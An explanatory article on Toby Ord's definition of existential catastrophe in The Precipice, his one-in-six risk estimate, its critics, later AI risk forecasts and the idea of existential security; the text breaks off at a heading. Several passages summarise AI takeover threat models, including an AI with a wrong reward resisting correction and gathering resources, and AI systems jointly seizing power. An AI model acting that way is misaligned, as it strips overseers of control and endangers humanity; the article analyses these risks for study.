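# Toby Ord's definition of existential risk in The Precipice (2020)

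## What Ord means by existential catastrophe and existential risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such a catastrophe. "Potential" here means what humanity and its successors could achieve in the futures still open to them.

Ord is an Oxford ethicist whose earlier work dealt with global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that humanity's power to destroy itself has outgrown its wisdom, and that within a few centuries people will either bring the danger under control or very probably lose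 everything humanity might have become. He calls this period "the Precipice" and dates its start to the first atomic explosion in 1945. He estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Both the argument and the estimate depend on which events count as existential catastrophes.

### From Bostrom's definitions to Ord's

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, describes the accompanying grid, which ranks risks by scope and intensity. Existential risks are those with "transgenerational" scope (they affect every generation that could come to exist, as well as people now alive) and "terminal"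 intensity.

By 2013 Bostrom had reworded the definition so that an existential risk threatened either the "premature extinction" of what he called "Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic and lasting loss of that life's potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe. Ord reaches the same result through the word "potential", because if humanity died out after fulfilling its potential, no existential catastrophe would have occurred.

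Ord's definition is much shorter than Bostrom's and omits the explicit mention of extinction. It still covers extinction, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent.

Ord uses "humanity" broadly, though the term looks narrower than "Earth-originating intelligent life". He chose it because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and he includes any new moral agents that humans give rise to. Animals and the environment still matter, because the value of what humanity does depends partly on its effects on them. Bostrom avoided naming the species for a similar reason. If people evolved or altered themselves until they no longer qualified as *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a disaster.

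The two phrases differ in one unusual case, which the researcher Michael Aird discusses in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Suppose humans die out and another intelligent species later evolves on Earth. Its members would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, but they would not be humanity's descendants. Under Ord's definition, humanity's extinction would still be an existential catastrophe, even if the new species goes on to achieve great things. Aird accepts that an existential catastrophe could therefore, in theory, turn out not to be overwhelmingly bad.

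Ord also distinguishes an existential catastrophe, which is the event, from existential risk, which is the chance of that event. Many writers conflate the two. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in a paper on biosecurity, assumed that each global pandemic arising from a certain kind of research had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Aird cites the phrase as an example of this confusion in an earlier post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, and quotes a comment on it by Beard and colleagues. Any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction, however small, so the figure makes sense only as the share of pandemics that would actually cause extinction, which is an existential catastrophe in Ord's terms.

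### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that becomes permanent: one without humans (extinction), one without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or one in which civilisation survives in a terrible form, "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

Ord uses "collapse" more strictly than people usually do when they talk about the end of the world. He means that people everywhere lose cities, writing and law, and go back to living as their ancestors did before farming. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a disaster that ends civilisation and ruins the environment so badly that humans can never rebuild and remain foragers. The collapse has to be worldwide, because a civilisation that survives on one continent can still grow and spread. It also has to be permanent, because even a dark age of a thousand years, though horrific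 for everyone who lived through it, would take up a small part of a future that might last millions of years.

The death toll alone therefore does not determine whether an event is an existential catastrophe. *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Kritika Maheshwari's review of the book, retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that Ord relies on. It compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people with one that kills everyone. The first would be far worse than anything in recorded history, but Ord would not call it an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuild, because humanity would still have its future.

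Ord thinks civilisation would probably recover from a collapse. European civilisation survived the Black Death, which killed up to half the people of Europe, so he infers that a disaster would probably have to kill more than half the population in every region of the world to cause a collapse at all. Separate peoples have built civilisations from nothing at least seven times, and survivors would have a head start because they would have crops, domestic animals, and ruins full of worked metal. If the largest surviving group were too small to sustain itself (estimates of the minimum run from hundreds of people to tens of thousands), Ord would count the outcome as extinction. The plague killed people but left the fields and the climate as they were, so it is weak evidence about disasters that damage those as well, which are the kind Ord has in mind when he calls a collapse unrecoverable.

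According to an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord divides dystopias by who wants them into enforced, undesired and desired forms. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Ord's own example is a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the whole globe and nobody can ever remove it.

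An undesired dystopia is harder to imagine, since nobody in it wants it. It can persist because people acting rationally as individuals may produce a result that is ruinous for everyone. The entry uses a toy example from the writer Scott Alexander. A society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but complies, because anyone who stopped alone would be killed.

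Most inhabitants of a desired dystopia are content with it. Ord's examples include a world permanently controlled by a single fundamentalist religion, a world that never notices some grave form of injustice, and a world in which people let machines that cannot feel replace them, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. Bostrom had imagined something close to this last case, an advanced society with intricate and clever structures but no conscious beings, and so nobody whose welfare matters.

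Bostrom instead divides existential risks into four classes by how far humanity gets towards technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that technology can give. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a hopelessly flawed way, or reach it in good order and later ruin its prospects. Ord's unrecoverable collapse falls under permanent stagnation, as does what Bostrom calls plateauing, in which progress levels off permanently somewhat above the present state. Ord has no separate heading for a plateau. If it counts as an existential catastrophe, it falls under dystopia, though that word poorly fits a world that might be more comfortable than today's.

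### How much potential must go

Ord counts a permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe even if some very minor kinds of flourishing remain possible or there is still a remote chance of recovery. He leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone and very little remain. In the Convergence Analysis post, Aird finds that "destruction" alone too easily suggests complete destruction, and prefers to speak of the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. Aird calls events that destroy a smaller share of it non-existential trajectory changes, which may still matter a great deal.

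The catastrophe need not be quick or even visible. On climate change, Ord worries less that humanity will end this century than that it will make a later end unavoidable, and he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return. He does want a catastrophe to involve some decisive event or period. If humanity kept its options open but wasted them, because people steadily mistreated one another or never got round to anything great, the result could be just as bad, but it would not be due to a catastrophe. Aird adds that the decisive moment may pass unnoticed, as in a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems gradually take the world off course and there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

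Under this definition, permanently fixing the world in its present state would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could otherwise achieve far more than it has so far. Ord's example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He concedes that "catastrophe" sounds wrong for an outcome whose only fault is that it falls far short of the best, but he compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. Their choice causes no immediate suffering, and the child may be perfectly happy that year, but they may have closed off most of the life the child could have had. The comparison illustrates well how a loss can be invisible. It is weaker as proof that humanity's case is the same, because people have seen what educated adults can do but have never seen a mature civilisation.

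### Potential and expected value

Five years before the book, Ord co-wrote a definition that did not use the word "potential". *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) begins with an example in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, with no chance of escape, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under a definition based on extinction, the catastrophe is the eruption, although most of the damage came with the takeover. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe.

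They then changed one detail, giving humanity a slight chance of escape. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the very kind of event that people should try to prevent. But if it does count and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees, and proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

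In 2020 Ord went back to "potential" and chose not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines it. Greaves tests three ways to define this, using the example of a global dictatorship that has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. To illustrate, suppose a free future is worth 100, a lasting dictatorship is worth 0, and a free future was certain before the takeover.

On one reading, potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. That value is 100 before the takeover and still 100 afterwards, because the regime might fall. By this measure humanity has lost nothing, which cannot be right. Greaves adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even extinction would leave potential untouched on this reading, because a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place.

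If potential means expected value, it is 100 before the takeover and 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 afterwards. Humanity has lost 99 percent of its potential, so the takeover counts as a catastrophe while the regime is still in power, before anyone knows whether it will last.

The remaining candidate, which Ord mentions in a note along with the first, is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Humanity at its best would dismantle the dictatorship, so the figure returns to about 100 and the loss disappears again. Greaves rejects this reading because lasting dictatorships frighten us precisely because people will not act for the best. She concludes that it is fine to define existential catastrophe by potential, but that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

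Her general test can be put in one line:

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinct)]

Here E stands for expected value, E(extinct) is its level if humanity died out at once and painlessly, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90 percent but thinks 50 percent is also reasonable. If extinction is worth 0, the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe at either threshold, since it reduces expected value by 99. A regime with a 30 percent chance of being overthrown would reduce it by 70, which makes it an existential catastrophe at the 50 percent threshold but not at the 90 percent one. The formula keeps the vagueness of Ord's wording because it doesn't fix α.

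The expected-value approach also has drawbacks. If the 1 percent hope is later lost, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this is a second existential catastrophe, although it is a loss of only one point, compared with 99 in the first. If the regime falls instead, expected value rises from 1 to 100. They coined the term "existential eucatastrophe" for such an event, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

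Greaves raises a subtler difficulty, which is that bad news could count as a catastrophe. Suppose the dictatorship is unshakeable, but only its inner circle knows this. When everyone else finds out, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, even though the discovery has made nothing worse. Greaves therefore counts only the change in value that an event would itself cause, and leaves out what it reveals.

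An expected-value definition also needs a separate condition that the loss be permanent. Without one, it would include a case Greaves imagines, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in unrelieved torment, and the world returns to normal by 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value equals that of extinction. But humanity's later prospects are unchanged, so on Ord's terms its potential survives. Ord's definition does not contain the word "permanent", but he plainly intends the condition, and in a later paper, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he writes of "irrevocably destroying" the potential.

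The two vocabularies agree about the standard cases, so the choice between them usually matters little. The blog post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that it does matter in practice, because ideas that began as rules of thumb have become fixed terms that lead people away from expected-value analysis. The dictatorship example partly supports this complaint. Anyone who reads "destruction of potential" as all-or-nothing will misjudge that case, and Ord allows for a remote chance of recovery only in the explanation that follows his definition.

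### The objection from contested values

The definition cannot avoid judgements of value. Maheshwari points out in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* that if potential meant all the futures still open to humanity, it would include futures of genocide and mass suffering, and it would be odd to mourn the loss of those. She suggests that potential should cover only good futures, or that the badness of extinction should rest on the loss of humanity's positive potential, and either change requires a judgement about which futures are good.

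People disagree about that, and their disagreement affects which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Many would call it a triumph if a civilisation never left Earth but, for the next several hundred million years, everyone lived as well as the most fortunate people do today. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness across all lives, may think this civilisation misses nearly all the value it could have attained by settling billions of worlds. According to the EA Forum entry, permanently entrenching a world with today's best living standards may count as a dystopia on that theory. People may also disagree about Bostrom's society without consciousness, which is a catastrophe on many moral theories but perhaps not for someone who cares above all about preventing suffering, because nobody in it suffers. The objection is that calling these outcomes "existential catastrophes" sounds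 like a factual claim but expresses one party's ethical views.

On Ord's definition, a civilisation that stays on Earth but could still leave has kept its potential, so its staying is not an existential catastrophe. The question of whether one had occurred would arise only if an event permanently prevented it from leaving. Greaves makes a related point about the word "event": one may think that settling space would be enormously good without calling the mere failure to do so a catastrophe, since that failure does not happen at any particular time.

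Ord also declines to say what the best future is. The 2015 paper had already used "value" to mean whatever people care about and want in the world, so that people with different ethics could use the same definition. In the book, he argues that humanity is still inexperienced and that later generations will probably understand both the world and morality better than people do now. He concludes that we should keep humanity's options open and leave the choice to them. He makes the same argument to people who suspect that humanity's future will do more harm than good, because it is worth finding out whether they are right, and humanity must survive to find out and act on the answer.

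This is a good reason not to write a theory of the good into the definition, but it does not make the definition neutral. Someone confident that a happy, permanent life on Earth is enough will see little loss in closing off other futures, and calling that a catastrophe requires thinking this person might well be wrong. The amount of disagreement also varies across the three kinds of catastrophe. A lasting global tyranny is terrible on almost any view. Extinction is more contested than it first appears, since some philosophers doubt that the absence of future people is bad in itself, though few of them would be indifferent to the deaths of eight billion. Whether the comfortable plateau counts as a catastrophe depends almost entirely on how much one thinks humanity could still become.

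## The estimate of one in six this century

Ord builds his one-in-six figure, which covers collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, from separate estimates for each source of danger. He lists them in Table 6.1 of *The Precipice*:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
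| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic (human-caused) risk** | **1 in 6** |
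| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

These estimates are Ord's personal degrees of belief. Aird, who collected such estimates in a public database in 2020, quotes Ord's warning that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". A slow harm such as climate change counts only if its point of no return falls within the hundred years. The "other" row includes permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The "unforeseen" row is for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

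### How the total arises

Adding up the individual rows gives 19 percent, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures in which two catastrophes would each have struck. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each:

0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.822

The factors stand for, in order, AI, the two 1-in-30 risks, the "other" risks, the three 1-in-1,000 risks, natural pandemics, and all natural risks together. The combined risk is 17.8 percent, close to one in six (16.7 percent). This calculation treats the risks as independent, which is only approximately true. If a badly governed world would mishandle several dangers at once, the risks overlap more and the total is lower.

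Unaligned AI accounts for more than half of the sum, and without it the total falls to just under 9 percent. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add only about 0.3 percent, so anyone disputing the one in six has to dispute the four largest rows.

Ord adds that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means about 3 to 30 percent, and changing that estimate alone across this range moves the total from 12 to 36 percent. For the estimates that are powers of ten, a factor of three is roughly how far they could move before rounding to a different power, so Ord is in effect expressing some confidence that he has the right order of magnitude.

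Estimates can differ widely even for the best-understood risks. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, the data scientist Stern (2023) cites a calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, who used the record of impacts on the Moon to put the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure, about 1 in 1 million, is 300 times higher. Part of the gap may arise because Ord also counts permanent collapse, which an asteroid could cause without killing everyone.

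Ord's estimates also take into account that he expects people to take the dangers more seriously as they grow. He says that his figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares that case to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, or about one in three, and thinks humanity will remove one of them in time. This assumption is generous, given his observation in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that humanity spends less on preventing such a catastrophe than on ice cream.

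### Ord's reasons for the figures

The estimates for natural risks are the easiest to defend because humans have lived with these risks for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been around two in a billion. At 1 in 10,000, it would have been about 82 percent. The argument is weaker for collapse or dystopia, since there was no civilisation for most of that time. It is also weaker for pandemics, which spread differently now that people fly, so Ord leaves "naturally" arising pandemics out of the natural total.

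There is no track record from which to estimate the risk from AI, so Ord starts from surveys in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 percent chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answers depended heavily on wording, and the date moved to 2138 when the question asked about occupations instead of tasks. He then argues that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, and that a system surpassing them in almost every domain could take that control away. The most promising designs at the time learned by maximising a reward, and nobody knew how to write human values into one. A capable system with the wrong reward would have an incentive to resist correction and gather resources, since both would help it obtain more reward.

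In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained his one in ten estimate for AI risk as the product of two guesses. He gave about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20 percent chance that they would then lose control of their future.

Ord bases his estimate for engineered pandemics mainly on how biotechnology might develop over the next hundred years, since past bioweapons killed relatively few people. He points to researchers who make pathogens more transmissible in order to study them, and to laboratories' poor record of containing pathogens. Techniques that once needed a leading laboratory soon become available to people with less skill, and as more people can use them, the chance grows that one of them wants to cause mass death. The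 Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that such people exist. Ord adds that rare, enormous events cause most deaths from war and terrorism, so a short and fairly mild history is weak evidence about the worst case.

It is unclear what "unaligned AI" includes. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control, but he also mentions people gradually handing over more power to AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. The table has no other row for AI, so either the one in ten covers all these routes, or Ord thinks the others are negligible, or he has left some of the risk uncounted. For example, the table doesn't show whether the estimate includes an AI that faithfully obeys a dictator, which would be aligned with its operator but could still help make a tyranny permanent.

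### The case for much lower figures

James Fodor argued in a critical 2020 review of the book that Ord greatly overestimated both of these risks. Aird's database lists Fodor's alternative estimates as 0.05 percent for unaligned AI, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure, and 0.0002 percent for extinction from an engineered pandemic, which is more than 10,000 times lower.

Fodor reached the pandemic figure by multiplying the probabilities of five conditions. A pathogen capable of causing extinction must be possible (1 percent), someone must be able to make it this century (10 percent), someone must actually make and release it (20 percent), and both public health measures (10 percent) and medicine (10 percent) must fail. If 7,000 survivors could keep the species going, the disease and its aftermath would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people, while the deadliest strain of Ebola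 kills about 90 percent of those it infects. An attacker could hardly test such a pathogen without being noticed. Fodor also objected that Ord counts the growing number of people who could misuse biotechnology but neglects the growing number who could use it to detect and cure disease.

The last point is fair. But Fodor estimated only the risk of extinction, whereas Ord's figure also includes unrecoverable collapse, which would require far fewer deaths. Fodor's estimate is also the product of five guesses, so it is very sensitive to them. Tripling all five would raise it 243-fold, to about 0.05 percent, though that is still far below one in thirty.

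Fodor gave a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives this century, then 10 percent each for its gaining the power to dominate humanity, having a reason to do so, and keeping control permanently. He argued that conquerors such as Genghis Khan succeeded more through loyalty and political skill than intellect, and that an AI in power might change its goals over time. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that future systems might have superhuman levels of whatever ability does bring power, and that a system hostile enough to subjugate people would be unlikely to relent. Shah estimated about 1 percent using Fodor's steps, and about 8 percent for the route he found more plausible, in which many AI systems take power together. These add up to most of Ord's one in ten, although Shah's inputs are also guesses.

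Fodor thought deep learning was too narrow and too dependent on clear scores to lead to general intelligence without substantially new ideas, but language models have since largely overcome both limits. His objection to Ord's method has held up better. Ord does not show how he derived his numbers, and says that they reflect more knowledge than he could distil into a few pages, so critics have little to check. Even if Fodor is right about both risks, substituting his figures into the table leaves a total of about 5.6 percent, nearly all of it from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, for which Ord's evidence is weakest.

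### What kind of probability this is

Stern assesses the figure as a statistician. On the traditional view, a probability is a frequency in repeated trials. One can test a forecaster's 1 in 6 chance of rain by collecting many such forecasts and checking whether it rained after a sixth of them, but nobody can do this for the end of humanity. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses a belief that evidence should update, but there is hardly any relevant evidence here. Stern concludes that Ord's numbers may rank the dangers usefully but that there is no basis for thinking their sizes are correct. Stern also suspects that the effect of "1 in 6" is mainly psychological, since it is alarming without sounding hysterical.

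Ord uses probability to mean the degree of belief that humanity ought to have in light of the best evidence, as courts and betting shops do, and he agrees that frequencies are the wrong idea here. But he needs more than a ranking of the risks, because a table with every figure a thousand times smaller would give the same order and would not support the claim that the present danger is unsustainable.

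Other estimation methods do not remove the difficulty. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and found no single best way to produce such claims.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases or from a trusted theory. Astronomers can use both to estimate the risk from asteroids, since they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and physics relates an asteroid's energy to the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor regard estimates of existential risk from AI as guesses because forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor a trusted theory to base them on.

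A good record on other questions does not help much either, because it cannot show whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to establish which is better. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk tend to be too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts.

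This is a strong objection to treating one in ten as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is small. A reader points out in a comment under the essay that if nobody can estimate the danger, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They suggest acting without a number by preferring policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader would also require these policies to hold up if the risk is high.

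### Ranking as a source of error

Another objection is that someone who draws up a list of uncertain estimates and picks out the largest will tend to pick one that they have overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. A similar effect occurs at auctions, where the winner is often the person who most overvalued the item.

In June 2026 a blogger simulated how large the effect might be for existential threats. Each run had 100 threats whose true probabilities followed a power law, so most were tiny and a few were much larger, with a probability ten times higher being ten times rarer. A simulated researcher misjudged each probability by a random factor, and about a third of the time the estimate was more than 100 times too high or too low. Over thousands of runs, the threat with the highest estimate typically had an estimated probability of 1 in 100 and a true probability closer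 to 1 in a million. The median overestimate was about 60,000-fold.

The curse also makes speculative threats look more dangerous relative to well-studied ones. When half the threats were well studied, with errors of around tenfold, and half were speculative, with errors of around a hundredfold, the top speculative threat looked 175 times more dangerous than the top well-studied one, although the well-studied threat was four times more dangerous. Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Since the largest risk in his table makes up most of his total, any such inflation would also raise the one-in-six estimate.

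The blogger acknowledges that nobody can check the model against real extinctions, and that the power law, borrowed from phenomena such as earthquakes and war deaths, is the part most likely to be wrong. The overestimate falls to about a thousandfold with only ten threats, shrinks if errors run in the same direction, and disappears under some combinations of assumptions. The result also depends on assuming that almost all the threats are negligible. Someone who sees specific reasons to fear machines more capable than people will not accept that AI is a random draw from such a population. If Ord's errors really were within a factor of three, the curse would be slight. The simulation is best taken as a reason to distrust that margin, but it is a weak basis for correcting his one-in-ten estimate for AI by any particular amount.

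### Ord's review of 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, four years after the book came out, Ord reassessed four of the risks and judged that climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading between the lower two of the four standard pathways, well below the worst one, on which many dire predictions are based. Scientists had also narrowed the estimated range of likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk had come from the extreme end of the old range, so the narrowing lowered Ord's estimate even though the climate had not changed.

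Nuclear risk had risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that provided about 45 percent of the field's funding had withdrawn. Ord had kept the nuclear figure low partly because there was no known scientific mechanism by which a war with existing arsenals could cause human extinction, but this would be less reassuring if arsenals grew.

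Ord found the picture on pandemics mixed. Covid exposed weak institutions and led to disappointingly little spending on defence against the next pandemic, but it also showed that vaccines could be ready within a year. New methods of detecting unknown pathogens and cleaning indoor air looked promising, but language models could help more people make dangerous pathogens.

Developments in AI had also been mixed. Competition between the largest technology companies had made matters worse, and government attention had improved them. The field had also moved from game-playing agents, the kind of system behind the book's main scenario, to language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text and are not inherently agents. Ord already expected people to build powerful agents out of language models. By 2026 they had done so, which makes the shift to language models less reassuring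 than it was.

Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of the risks had changed that much. This is consistent with what he always said about precision, but it makes the table poorly suited to tracking change, since a risk could double without altering its entry.

### Other forecasts of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate these risks more systematically in a 2022 tournament. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent.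 Few people changed their minds, although the tournament paid participants for persuading others.

The tournament's question was narrower than Ord's. A future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines would count towards his one in ten but not towards the tournament's figures. The forecasts also date from late 2022, before most of the progress that has since alarmed AI researchers.

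A newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, uses AI systems to make the forecasts. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the forecast chance of AI killing around a tenth of the world's population is under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Such a disaster would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. The project also forecasts smaller losses of life and money. Observers can check these forecasts, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can test predictions of extinction.

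Some prominent AI researchers gave much higher figures in 2026. Evan Hubinger, identified by Shendruk (2026) in *Stop trusting the extinction math* as head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk glosses this as "by 2030", which is less than half that time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

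| Forecaster | Outcome | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | about 2036 | over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | unspecified | about 50% |

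Hubinger's number is similar to Ord's but far more pessimistic, because it covers a narrower outcome and a tenth of the time. These researchers know the systems well, but their figures are not a random sample of expert opinion, because people are more likely to work on AI safety if they already think the danger is great. Even so, the estimates vary by much more than Ord's factor of three, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent. The superforecasters' estimates are far below that range, and Irving's is above it. Counting futures in which people survive but lose control would, if anything, raise Irving's figure further.

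## Existential security: making the risk low and keeping it low

Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk covers only the next hundred years. If humanity survives them and the risk stays that high, it will face the same odds in every later century. Ord therefore proposes a longer-term goal called existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low".

### The arithmetic of survival

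Over a long enough future, any constant risk makes catastrophe practically certain, because the chance of lasting several centuries is the product of the chances of lasting each one. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity has a (5/6)^10 chance of lasting ten centuries, about 16 percent. Cutting the risk to 1 percent helps a great deal, but the chance of lasting a hundred centuries is still only 0.99^100, about 37 percent. Aird's *What is existential security* quotes Ord's calculation that at 1 percent humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is 5 percent of the time it has already existed.

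A falling risk can give a very different result. If it starts at one in six and halves every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is:

(1 − 1/6) × (1 − 1/12) × (1 − 1/24) × … ≈ 0.70

Nearly all the risk falls in the first four centuries. The chance of surviving them is about 72 percent, and the chance of surviving all later centuries as well is less than two percentage points lower. In Ord's own example, the risk starts at 1 percent per century and falls by a tenth each century, which gives a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

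The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it were 1/6 this century, then 1/7, 1/8 and so on, it would approach zero, but so would humanity's chance of survival, which would be one in three after ten centuries and about 5 percent after a hundred. Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the risks of all the centuries add up to a finite total. The halving series adds up to 1/3, whereas 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + … grows without limit. Ord puts the idea less formally when he asks humanity to set a "risk budget" for its entire future and share it out carefully between generations.

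Aird adds that the risk doesn't have to keep falling forever if the future has an end. If the last stars die in a trillion years and the risk until then is 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk is only about 1 percent. The risk also doesn't have to reach zero, which Ord considers impossible.

### How Ord would reach it

Ord divides the work into two tasks that can go on at once: preserving humanity's potential by getting through the present dangers, and protecting it by building lasting safeguards. He compares the first to fighting a fire and the second to making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. In 2024 he judged that the world was still mainly fighting fires. As lasting safeguards, he had in mind international norms, followed by treaties and institutions to govern existential risk. He expected substantial progress to take decades.

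Keeping the risk falling does not necessarily require more effort every century. An institution that investigates new dangers can keep doing so for later generations, and new dangers may stop appearing if technology eventually reaches a limit.

Ord also thinks humanity has to become wiser. In a 2020 podcast, he compared it to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble but rarely thinks beyond the next few hours. He doesn't recommend slowing technology down, because if one country held back, others would move ahead and create similar risks. He would rather build institutions that help countries act in their common interest. As he told Wiblin and colleagues, Britain has about 1 percent of the world's people, so a British government that counts only its own citizens will undervalue a reduction in existential risk by a factor of about 100, even before considering future generations.

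### Risk factors and security factors

Some of the most useful work may not target any of the dangers in Ord's table. He calls something a risk factor if it raises the total existential risk, whether or not it could destroy humanity's potential by itself, and a security factor if it lowers the total. The size of a risk factor is how much lower the total risk over the coming century would be without it.

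Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He guessed in the interview that removing the chance of such a war would cut existential risk this century by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his one in six estimate for total risk is one in 60, which is nearly 17,000 times his figure for asteroids and comets. He put the direct risk from climate change at 0.1 percentage points, and estimated that it adds between 0.1 and 1 points as a risk factor, because it strains governments and leaves them less able to deal with other problems. Better education might be a security factor.

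These amounts overlap, so they cannot be added together. For example, people might handle AI better in a world without great-power war, and the same reduction would then count towards both. Ord also called the idea dangerous because people can present almost any good cause as a security factor. He feared that those worried about existential risk would drift into work that many others already do, leaving neglected dangers such as engineered pandemics with even less attention.

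### The long reflection

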